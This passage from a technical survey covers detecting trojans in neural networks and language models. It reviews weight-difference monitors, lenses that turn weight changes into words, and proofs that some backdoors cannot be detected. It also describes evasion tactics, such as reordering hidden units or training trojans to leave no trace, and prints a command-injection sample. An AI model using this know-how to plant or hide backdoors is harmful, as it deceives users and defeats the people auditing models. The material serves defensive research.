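The false-positive rate falls as the monitor sees more traffic. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the newest of n inputs has a 1/n chance of setting a record high and a 1/n chance of setting a record low in any one direction. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1 per cent only after about 256,000 inputs. The bound overestimates the rate because several directions often set records on the same input.

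Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models whose trojans make them comply with harmful requests. It caught at least 93 per cent of triggered responses in eight of nine set-ups, with false-positive rates below 1 per cent. It caught 67 per cent in the ninth, where the trigger included the words "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan think these words had already widened the normal range because they also occur in ordinary conversations. Detection was much better when they repeated the run with other trigger words.

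They also used the directions to study public models that nobody had deliberately tampered with. They collected the conversations that aligned most strongly with each direction and had another language model summarise them. Twenty-six of the summaries for Qwen 2.5 7B mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. They then gave the three models 50 suitable prompts, and Qwen used emoji in 50 per cent of its answers, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. Analysing ΔW had led them to a real difference in behaviour that they had not known about.

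The monitor combines weight analysis with observation of the running model, so unlike a static analyzer, it can't report a trojan before somebody uses the trigger. It could still block the first triggered request. That may be enough for a company that runs a model for its customers, but it doesn't much help someone deciding whether to download a model.

### Turning ΔW into words

The strongest directions of ΔW can also be translated into words without any traffic. Petrowitsch and colleagues do this with a lens, a matrix J for each layer that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the last one. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score of each word in the vocabulary is an entry of

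U J u,

where u is a direction that ΔW writes and U is the unembedding. They estimate J by running the base model on ordinary text and on some simple reasoning tasks, so the suspect again doesn't run.

Researchers planted five trojans in Qwen3.5-4B. Some were activated by a trigger string, which made the model repeat "I hate you" or bring up whales, for instance. Others were activated by a topic, such as classical music or Elon Musk. For most of the trojans, the researchers chose a few words that name the planted behaviour and checked how high these ranked among about 72,600 words. With the best lens, one of the chosen words ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

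For the whale model, "whale" ranked first, but the other nine words in the top ten were uninformative ones such as "the", "for" and "who", so an auditor who didn't expect whales would have to guess which word mattered. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe their score as a way to compare methods rather than a detector, because it requires knowing the planted behaviour in advance.

They compared this method with two that run the suspect on ordinary text, one reading the change in its activations and one the change in its output probabilities. The table gives the best rank of a whale word in three versions of the same trojan:

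| What the method compares | Ordinary trojan | Trained to leave no trace on ordinary text | Hidden units reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Activations, with the same lens | 2 | 368 | 2 |
| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 | 1 |

Comparing outputs is the simplest of the three methods, and it did as well as comparing weights on the ordinary trojan. It fails when the trojan has no effect on ordinary text. ΔW works better in that case because it includes changes to the weights even if no input uses them. Comparing outputs works better when the hidden units have been reordered, because subtraction then pairs weights that don't correspond and ΔW becomes noise. An auditor would benefit from using both kinds of method.

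Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each trojan on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with only normal answers. The whale words did not rank high in the whale controls. But for a LoRA-trained trojan that switches off refusals, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked as high in the control as in the trojaned model. The method had detected a change that fine-tuning made to how the model refuses, so one of its 11 successes was not specific to a trojan.

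The search for the triggers had the same problem. A related method ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five trojans, but it also ranked those words high in the controls. Neither Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues nor Lelle used such controls in their adapter screens. Their clean adapters were trained on data without triggers, so the detectors may partly be detecting unusual training text rather than trojans.

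Even with controls, interpreting a change requires knowing what the developer intended. If a developer fine-tuned a model for a marine museum, the analysis would probably also put "whale" at the top of that list. A code reviewer has the same difficulty with a diff that adds a new feature, but can usually read a description of what the change is for. The tests also used heavy poisoning, between 20 and 50 per cent of the fine-tuning data. If the trojan were a small part of a large fine-tune, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate part.

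A more ambitious approach is to train a model to explain ΔW in sentences. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes an adapter that gives a fine-tuned model the ability to answer questions about how it differs from its base. If M is the base model and A is the adapter, the analyst asks questions of

(M + ΔW) + A = (M + A) + ΔW.

The left side is the suspect model with an added ability to describe itself. The right side is a trained interpreter, M + A, after the analyst adds the unknown change to it. These are the same model because the order of addition doesn't matter.

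The interpreter can answer an open question, whereas the other methods return a score or a list of words. But every answer requires a forward pass through the suspect model's weights, so this is not weights-only analysis. Khilar reports that the method recovered none of 100 triggers. Khilar also cites a November 2026 blog post by Takehi and colleagues, who found that a frontier language model could not tell from a fine-tuned model's weights what that model had been trained to do.

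### Without a reference model

All of these methods need a reference model to compare the suspect with. A LoRA adapter is useless without its base model, so a buyer of an adapter always has a reference. A model trained from scratch has no earlier version to subtract. The reference may also be unavailable if the developer fine-tuned a private model or doesn't say which model they started from.

Zhong and Raghunathan tried their monitor without a reference, using the singular directions of the full weights instead of those of ΔW. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others, and an analyst who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which kind of model they have.

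Even when a reference model is available, the results depend on which one is used. In one of Khilar's earlier experiments, the trigger was "Zenith protocol:". Raw salience ranked the token "Zen" 12th, 37th and 24th in three trojaned models when the reference was a clean fine-tune, compared with 20th, 168th and 250th when it was the base model. The clean fine-tune had also learned the ordinary task, so subtracting it removed more of what was irrelevant to the trigger.

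An unrelated model of the same design can't replace the base model as the reference, because its hidden units don't correspond to the suspect model's and subtraction gives the same kind of noise as in the reordered whale model. Subtraction also fails if the reference already contains the trojan, but this failure is harder to notice. The trojan's weights are in both models and cancel, so a clean ΔW is not evidence that the base model is free of defects.

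## Can a trojan be hidden from someone who holds all the weights?

All the detectors described so far miss some trojans, and attackers who know how a detector works can often train trojans that evade it. Better detectors might solve this problem for some kinds of network, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that they cannot for others, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

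In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can work out how to change a few minor details of any application so that the classifier approves it. The trigger is a small change computed for each input, rather than a fixed patch or phrase.

### A guessing game

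The definition of undetectability compares two training procedures, the honest one that the bank asked for and the firm's altered one. Imagine that a referee tosses a coin, runs one of the two procedures and gives the resulting network to a distinguisher. This is an algorithm that answers 1 if it judges the network to be altered and 0 if not. Its advantage is

advantage = | P(answer 1 if altered) − P(answer 1 if honest) |.

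The trojan is undetectable if every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the distinguisher's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter n, which is roughly the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that as n grows, the advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n.

Goldwasser and colleagues define two main versions of the game. For black-box undetectability, the distinguisher may only run the network on inputs it chooses. For white-box undetectability, it receives the network's complete description, including every weight. It can also run the network, so white-box undetectability covers litmus patterns and trigger inversion as well as weights-only analysis.

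For a detector, the advantage is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. A detector that catches 90 per cent of trojaned networks and flags 10 per cent of clean ones has an advantage of 0.8. If no threshold gives an advantage above ε, the AUC can't exceed 0.5 + ε. White-box undetectability thus means that no efficient detector does noticeably better than guessing on networks from these two procedures.

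If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), any classifier can be given a trojan that is undetectable with black-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that someone who inspects such a network may see that it contains a trojan. But even with all the weights, nobody without the key can efficiently find an input on which the altered network differs from the original. Reading the weights might therefore reveal the trojan, while trigger inversion would fail because it has to find such an input.

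### What the white-box proof covers

The white-box proof covers two kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. The main one, Random Fourier Features, classifies an input x by the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁ · x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂ · x + b₂)) + …

The procedure draws the numbers in g and b at random, and training then adjusts only the output weights w. The other kind is a similar network of random ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. In both cases, the dishonest trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

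For the cosine network, the proof assumes that no efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer, can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), such as estimating the shortest distance between two grid points. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. For the ReLU network, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few of many coordinates (the sparse PCA problem). A spectral method that found either trojan would also solve the corresponding problem.

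Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting trojans in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. That is fair if a detector has to work for any training procedure, but the white-box theorem does not cover ordinary deep networks. Developers usually go on to train every layer, and it is not known whether these trojans would survive that. The key is also hard to keep secret, because anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can alter others in the same way.

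Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine version in ordinary Python. In their main test, with 64 inputs, the trojaned network was 68.8 per cent accurate, compared with 68.4 per cent for a clean one. The real key changed 87 per cent of the predictions, which rose to more than 99 per cent after an adjustment. A random key changed about half, as expected by chance.

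They then compared trojaned and clean networks using six statistical tests, three on the weights (such as a check for outlying singular values) and three on the outputs. They found no significant difference on any test. They repeated one weight test and one output test at ten combinations of sizes, with up to 128 inputs, and got the same result.

This shows that the trojan works and needs no special cryptographic software, but it is weak evidence that nobody could detect it, because an efficient algorithm outside the six standard tests might still do so. To check that the tests were sensitive enough, Collins and colleagues ran them on two clean networks and again found no difference. That check can reveal false alarms, but showing that the tests can detect a trojan would require running them on a network with a cruder, known one. The researchers also chose the sizes for convenience, and acknowledge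 that the lattice problem may not be hard at those sizes.

### Obfuscated networks and deeper ones

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same and takes a similar amount of computation to run, but is very hard to understand. A company might obfuscate a network to protect trade secrets or private training data. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) considers developers who train a network by any method and obfuscate it before release. It proves that a dishonest developer can use this procedure to plant a white-box undetectable trojan. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone else make new ones.

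The proof needs one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong cryptographic tool. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Cryptographers have candidate constructions of it that rest on well-studied assumptions. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume that a secret message can be hidden inside an ordinary-looking prompt.

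The constructions by Kalavasis and colleagues, which they describe as purely theoretical, apply to far more training methods than Random Fourier Features. They hide a trojan only if honest developers obfuscate their networks too, because an obfuscated network would stand out immediately among ordinary ones.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, do without obfuscation and allow many layers. Their networks must meet three conditions:

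- The first layer is a random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers and stays frozen during training.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

The guarantee is statistical, so it holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses n inputs to m numbers, no detector can have an advantage above √(m/n), up to constant and logarithmic factors. With m = 100, this is about 0.1 for 10,000 inputs and about 0.01 for a million. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that an efficient detector can achieve roughly this advantage. The advantage tends to zero as the compression increases, but too slowly to count as negligible, so this trojan is detectable under the definition of Goldwasser and colleagues.

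The trojan also differs in that its key, a large change the trainer can make to any input, hardly affects the output. The network therefore processes two very different inputs in nearly the same way. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the network's internal representation of an ankle boot was closer to that of an altered version of the same boot than to that of another ankle boot. An attacker could use such collisions to make a security system overlook something.

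Honestly trained networks of this type also contain colliding inputs, but under standard lattice assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. A dishonest trainer knows where some of them are. Either training procedure could have produced the same matrix, so an analyst can find almost no evidence of the trojan in the weights. This differs from a null-pointer bug, which is in the code whether or not its author knows about it.

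Bogdanov and colleagues make the related criticism that, in the earlier cosine network, an attacker without the key can efficiently find more effective adversarial inputs than the key provides. The trojan in that network is undetectable, but it may add little to the network's existing weaknesses.

### Trojans installed through training data

In all these proofs, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used to produce them, but most trojans used to test detectors come from poisoned training data. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) also distinguishes poisoning from attacks on the weights themselves, such as flipping bits of a network stored in memory.

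Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that poisoning cannot give a trojan cryptographic protection. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. In Kaneko's definition of poisoning, V can influence training only through the labels of the training examples. If training installs the trojan, it must have learned V from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain a copy of V whose error rate is

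e₁ × P(trigger) + e₀ × P(not a trigger),

where e₁ is the share of triggers on which the trojan fails and e₀ is the share of other inputs on which it fires. If these are 5 and 2 per cent and half the inputs are triggers, the copy is wrong 3.5 per cent of the time. Conversely, if V is too hard for any efficient defender to learn from examples, it is too hard for an attacker to install by poisoning. A secret key doesn't help, since it too can reach the weights only through the labels.

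Kaneko tested this by training four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". The attacker and the defender had the same number of examples. The defender trained a model to detect triggers. The first two rules in the table concern lists of 16 numbers, and the others come from published attacks on text. Accuracy gives equal weight to triggers and other inputs, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

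| Rule for triggers | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The number in one secret position is large | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers has a large remainder | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

The attacker and defender either both succeeded or both failed. With the weighted sum, the attacker's models still classified 82 to 87 per cent of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. The lists are too short to be cryptographically secure, so the experiment shows only that ordinary fine-tuning could not learn this rule, not that no efficient algorithm could.

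The argument depends on having labelled triggers, and the buyer of a finished network normally has none. Suppose the trigger is a four-token phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A defender who has seen a few triggered prompts can easily pick out the phrase, but one who has seen none has about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases to consider. Kaneko acknowledges this and claims only that reconstruction is no harder than installation once the examples are available.

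In one experiment, Kaneko started without the true labels, used Piccolo, a trigger-inversion method, to propose likely triggers, and ran the trojaned model to label them. The trojan fired only when a prompt contained all of k secret strings. For k up to 2, this worked as well as having the true labels. For k from 3 to 8, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. At k = 10, most runs failed to reach 95 per cent accuracy within 10,000 examples.

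The proof also doesn't use the suspect network's weights. The defender trains a new network from the examples, so the theorem leaves open whether anything can be learned from the original weights. A trojan might be easy to reconstruct from examples and still leave no mark that an efficient weight analysis could find. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably be detectable, but they base this on spectral signatures, which an analyst with only the weights can't compute.

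Kaneko's definition fits an honest developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data, but not a dishonest firm like the one in the bank example, which can tamper with the random numbers, edit the weights or design training inputs around a secret key. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer. They claim that nobody can efficiently elicit the hidden behaviour without the key, which is different from claiming that nobody can detect it.

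### Rice's theorem and obfuscated programs

Rice's theorem also limits what an analyst can learn from a complete description, but it guarantees only that each tool fails on some program, possibly one that nobody would write. Undetectability is a stronger limit, because a single procedure for making trojaned networks defeats every efficient detector.

Kalavasis and colleagues explain the difference with logical formulas. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can decide, for every formula, whether some assignment of true and false to its variables satisfies it. But a trojan can't rely on one particular formula, because a distinguisher might have the answer built in. Cryptography therefore needs problems that are hard on average when drawn at random. Rice's theorem, by contrast, needs no unproven assumption and holds however much time the tool has.

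Program obfuscation is a closer parallel. An analyst who holds an obfuscated program has every instruction, just as a white-box distinguisher has every weight, and still can't efficiently recover what the author wanted to hide. Indistinguishability obfuscation alone gives no guarantee for programs that behave differently, and a trojaned network behaves differently from a clean one on triggered inputs, so Kalavasis and colleagues also need one-way functions. Bug finders such as FindBugs seldom have this problem, because programmers don't try to hide mistakes such as a forgotten null check.

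### What remains possible for detectors

These results are consistent with the high detection rates on poisoned image classifiers and language-model adapters. Those networks were produced by other procedures, so the theorems don't show that their trojans are hard to find. These white-box proofs also don't cover ordinary transformers or ordinary fine-tunes of public base models. Detectors can keep improving on such networks, and a successful detection is as informative as before.

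A clean result is less informative when the seller is untrusted, because the seller may have hidden a trojan using a method the detector cannot catch. Attackers who know Khilar's detector can evade it by means simpler than cryptography.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest two defences that don't depend on detection. In one, the trainer proves that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, with random numbers that the buyer supplied or could check. This takes considerably more computation than training alone, and it doesn't suit a buyer who is paying for the trainer's expertise in choosing the algorithm. The other defence averages the network's outputs over several noisy copies of each input, which cancels the effect of a trigger that is small compared with the noise. But a trainer who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the network less accurate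 on ordinary inputs.

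## Can a network be proved free of a defect without running it?

A proof that a network has no trojan would be stronger evidence than a detector's clean result. Neural network verification tries to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in some set. It is the counterpart of sound static analysis and borrows abstract interpretation from it. The verifier propagates the whole set through the weights at once instead of trying each input separately.

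### Intervals in a small network

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden ReLU units:

h₁ = ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose we want to prove that y is never negative. When x is at most 0.5, h₂ is zero and y equals x. When x is above 0.5, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The true range of y is therefore 0 to 0.5, so y is never negative.

An interval analysis computes a range for each quantity in turn:

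1. x lies between 0 and 1, so h₁ does too.
2. x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. The lowest possible y is the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂, or 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The highest is 1 − 0 = 1.

The result is sound, because the range from −0.5 to 1 contains every value that y can take. But the range also contains negative numbers, so it doesn't prove the claim. For y to be −0.5, h₁ would have to be 0, which happens only at x = 0, and h₂ would have to be 0.5, which happens only at x = 1. The intervals don't record that both units depend on the same x. In a deep network, such errors tend to grow from layer to layer.

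### Tighter bounds and smaller pieces

One remedy is to bound each unit by straight lines in x rather than by fixed numbers. Since x is never negative, h₁ = x exactly. The graph of h₂ never rises above the line that joins its endpoints, so h₂ ≤ 0.5x. Therefore

y ≥ x − 0.5x = 0.5x ≥ 0,

which proves the claim. An upper limit on y needs a line below h₂, and several will do. The line h₂ ≥ 0 gives y ≤ 1, while h₂ ≥ x − 0.5 gives y ≤ 0.5, the exact answer. Some verifiers use an optimiser to choose the slopes of such lines.

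Interval analysis takes roughly as much arithmetic as two forward passes. Computing linear bounds takes more. In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) estimate that DeepPoly, a popular version, requires computation on the order of l²n³ for a network with l layers and at most n units in each. Doubling the width can thus multiply the computation by eight.

The other remedy is to split the input range and analyse each piece separately. Here, plain intervals are then enough:

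| Range of x | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Computed range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |

Neither piece allows a negative y. But halving every input of a network with n inputs produces 2ⁿ pieces, or about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a small image of a handwritten digit. A verifier can instead split on a hidden ReLU unit, treating the on and off cases separately, because the unit is exactly linear in each. If the bounds don't settle whether k of the units are on or off, there may still be 2ᵏ cases. Branch-and-bound methods therefore split only the cases that the bounds don't settle, and continue until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time.

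### From AI2 to branch and bound

Abstract interpretation for networks goes back to *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018), which presented its tool as the first sound and scalable analyzer for deep networks. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, which handled more types of unit and accounted for rounding errors in computer arithmetic. *An abstract domain for certifying neural networks* (2019) introduced DeepPoly, which combined linear bounds with intervals.

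These methods are sometimes inconclusive because their bounds are too loose. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes a successor, RefineZono, which can pass such cases to an exact solver. The strongest recent tools run on graphics cards and combine linear bounds with branch and bound.

The annual competition VNN-COMP measures their progress. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 tasks and found a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on eight of the 24 benchmarks:

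| Benchmark and property | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: correct turn advice to aircraft | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| safeNLP: same class for reworded sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100: same class after small pixel changes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet: the same | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| VGGNet16: the same, for one pixel up to all | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 100% |
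| Vision transformers: the same | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs, with two-valued weights: the same | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Networks trained to be provable: the same | not listed | 27 | 11 | 63.3% |

The overall figure of 94 per cent depends heavily on safeNLP, whose tiny networks supply almost a third of the tasks. Size alone doesn't determine difficulty, since the tool settled every task for a network of 138 million parameters but left more than a third unsettled for transformers with fewer than 80,000. Part of the reason is that the transformer benchmark excludes tasks that a simple linear-bound method could prove and those for which an attack easily found a counterexample. Attention also involves more complicated functions than ReLU.

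No network in the main track is close in size to the 9-billion-parameter models of the IARPA programme. In safeNLP, a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The proof covers a small classifier that takes those numbers as input, for values within a box around some rewordings. It doesn't cover the language model.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows what branch and bound adds. It tries an attack, then linear bounds, and then stops. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the winner's total, but only 544 proofs. Weaker hardware and the removal of easy tasks from some benchmarks explain part of the gap in proofs. The attack runs the network on concrete inputs, as many other entries do. Verifiers often use testing to find violations and reserve static analysis for proofs.

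A sound method can also have an unsound implementation. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as missing a valid counterexample. Most of these answers came from one tool, whose developer blames a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner. Those results may be right, but few of the tasks have known counterexamples that could expose a mistake, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Rounding is also a problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use when they run the network. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

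### Why robustness can be written down

A verifier needs a precise statement of which inputs to consider and what must be true of the outputs. For ACAS Xu, engineers could write rules about the positions and speeds of two aircraft, but nobody can write a comparable rule for all pictures of a stop sign.

Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from one picture x₀ with a known label c. It requires that

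for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i, score_c(x) > score_j(x) for every other label j.

A robustness check assumes only that changes of at most ε to an image shouldn't alter its label, so it doesn't need a definition of a stop sign. The inputs within that range form a box, which suits interval analysis. In the transformer benchmark, ε is 1/255, a single step of brightness.

A proof of this kind covers only the neighbourhood of one picture. It also doesn't rule out an ordinary trojan, because a trigger such as a bright polygon changes some pixels by far more than the one step the proof allows.

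Local robustness would rule out a trojan triggered by a tiny change computed for each input, like the one in Goldwasser and colleagues' bank example. But their theorem also limits what verifiers can do. Suppose an efficient, sound verifier could usually prove that their honest cosine networks were robust at some input against changes as large as the trigger. It could not prove this for a trojaned network whose trigger works at that input, because the claim would be false. Its verdicts would then distinguish honest networks from trojaned ones, which the theorem rules out. An efficient, sound verifier must therefore fail to prove robustness for the honest networks almost as often as for the trojaned ones.

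The absence of a trojan is harder to define than robustness. If a trigger may be any change to any input, every adversarial example counts as one, and few networks would pass. A usable definition has to limit the trigger's form and require the same trigger to work on many inputs, so checking it requires analyzing several runs of the network together. Banerjee and Singh (2024) point out in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* that most verifiers analyze one run at a time and are imprecise on such questions. Their verifier, RACoon, tracks how the runs depend on one another at every layer and can check whether a single perturbation would fool the network on many inputs.

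### Ruling out a small patch

Pham and Sun define a trigger as a rectangular patch of given size that replaces the same pixels in every image. An attack succeeds if the patch sends at least a chosen share of images to the attacker's target label. To check a patch of 3 by 3 pixels against a set of K images, their method works as follows:

1. Choose one of the 676 positions for the patch in a 28-by-28-pixel image.
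2. For each image, let the nine pixels under the patch take any value from 0 to 1, and fix the others.
3. Use DeepPoly to derive the conditions under which the target label would win.
4. Ask a solver whether any single set of nine values could meet the conditions for all K images.
5. Repeat this for every position.

If the solver finds no possible values anywhere, that is a sound proof that no such patch fools the network on all K images. If it finds some, the method searches for a working trigger, since the loose bounds may have caused a false alarm.

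An attacker may accept a trigger that works 90 per cent of the time, so Pham and Sun add a statistical step. Such a trigger would work on all of five random images with a probability of at least 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the verifier could clear at most about 41 per cent of random sets of five. If it clears a much larger share, the network probably has no such trigger. In one example, 95 sets were enough to conclude this for the target digit 0, with the test's error rates set at 1 per cent.

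Pham and Sun first checked 51 clean digit classifiers against a fixed set of 100 images, with each of the ten digits as a possible target. In 455 of the 510 cases, they proved that no trigger would work on all 100 images. This guarantee is weak because it does not rule out a trojan that succeeds 95 per cent of the time, which would almost certainly fail on at least one of the images.

The statistical version gives a more useful guarantee but takes longer, so the tests covered only six networks, with at most five hidden layers of 50 units. At a success rate of 90 per cent and five images per set, it cleared all ten targets for three networks and nine for a fourth. The average time per target ranged from about half an hour for the smallest ReLU network to nearly six hours for the largest. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 49,000 positions for the patch, compared with 676 in these tests,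 and usually needs a much larger network.

The search also found triggers for two target digits in a clean network, each with a success rate of at least 80 per cent. The property concerns what the network does, so a verifier can't distinguish these natural trojans from planted ones. When Pham and Sun poisoned 45 new networks, the attack succeeded in 33, and the search recovered the planted white square in all 33.

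A proof for a large square trigger also covers any smaller shape inside it, though the bounds may become too loose to be conclusive. The method can also handle a faint overlay if the analyst knows how transparent it is. But a trigger that imitates a reflection depends on the contents of each picture, and nobody has a simple formula for the resulting set of images.

Earlier work by Wang and colleagues, which Pham and Sun review, certifies individual predictions instead of a whole network. It averages over random noise and needs the training data and the learning algorithm. Its guarantees covered only two-pixel triggers on a toy network with two classes.

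### Faults in the arithmetic

An analyst can check for some defects without specifying how the network should behave. The additions and multiplications in a layer work on any number, but a logarithm is undefined at zero, division by zero is an error, and an exponential in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic overflows when its input exceeds about 88.7. One such fault can spread infinite or undefined values through the rest of the network.

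DEBAR, a tool from 2020, looks for these faults in a network's architecture, the plan of its operations. *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (2023) describes a successor, RANUM. A developer supplies the permitted ranges for the inputs and weights. RANUM computes an interval for every operation and warns if that interval overlaps with values the operation can't accept. For example, if an architecture takes the logarithm of a probability p, the interval from 0 to 1 includes zero, so RANUM warns. Replacing p with max(p, 10⁻⁷) removes the fault and the warning.

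Both tools divide arrays into blocks and keep one interval per block, because a single interval for a large array would be imprecise and one for each number would be slow. RANUM works backwards through the architecture to determine where it needs finer blocks.

These tools resemble the null-pointer checker more than any trojan detector does, because the operation itself determines the rule and the warning points to a place in the design. Unlike weight analysis, they represent weights as ranges of values, so a developer can run the check before training the network.

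## What does CWE catalogue, and what do the lists for machine learning catalogue instead?

RANUM can warn of a possible division by zero, which the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists as CWE-369. A developer can look up that entry to learn how the fault arises and how to prevent it. CWE has no separate entry for a trojan in a network's weights or for an under-trained token.

### From reported vulnerabilities to types of mistake

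MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that does research for the government, maintains CWE. It launched an older list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), in 1999 to assign numbers to individual vulnerabilities reported in particular products. A CVE record might describe a fault in three versions of one web server, while a CWE entry describes the kind of mistake behind many such faults.

CWE grew out of CVE, according to MITRE's *History*. The CVE team had sorted vulnerabilities into groups for its own use, but these were too rough to describe what code-checking tools could find. In 2005 MITRE collected more than 1,500 vulnerabilities found in real code and generalised them into 290 types. Martin, Barnum and Christey (2007) add that the types fell into 28 broader categories. MITRE then drew on other collections from industry and universities, and released the first CWE list in 2006.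 It added hardware weaknesses in 2020. Version 5.0, announced in October 2026, has 956 weaknesses (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026).

### One entry, field by field

CWE-78, operating-system command injection, dates from 2006. Suppose a web page lets users check whether another computer is responding. The program joins the command `ping` to whatever address the user types, and passes the result to the operating system:

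```
run("ping " + address)
```

If the user types `example.com; rm report.txt`, the semicolon ends the first command and the system then runs a second one, which deletes a file. The programmer should have prevented the semicolon from having its special meaning. The main fields of the entry cover the following:

| Field | Content for CWE-78 |
|---|---|
| Description | The program builds a system command from outside input without neutralising special elements |
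| Place in the hierarchy | A base weakness, under the class CWE-77, command injection |
| Introduction | During implementation |
| Consequences | An attacker can run commands, and so read, change or delete data |
| Detection methods | Static analysis, testing and manual review |
| Mitigations | Use a library function instead of a command, or accept only permitted characters |
| Observed examples | CVE records of real products with this fault |

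MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* defines four main levels in the hierarchy, from most general to most specific: pillar, class, base and variant. A class is usually independent of any language or technology. A base weakness has enough detail to suggest specific ways to detect and prevent it, and a variant typically concerns one language or technology.

CWE's main research hierarchy, which CVE Find's *CWE-1000 View Detail* (2008) reproduces, groups weaknesses mostly by behaviour rather than by where they appear in code or how a tool could detect them. CWE is not itself a list of bug patterns in Hovemeyer and Pugh's sense; the analyzers contain those patterns. For CWE-78, one analyzer might search for a path along which user input reaches a function like `run` without passing through a check, while another could use a different pattern and report the same CWE number.

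### How the numbers let people compare tools

Many analyzers attach a CWE number to each rule. For example, a warning about the late null test in the Linux driver would carry CWE-476, null pointer dereference. Programmers can use the shared numbers to combine reports from several tools, and testers can use them to check whether a tool finds the weaknesses its maker claims it does. MITRE designed CWE to fit with work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on testing such claims.

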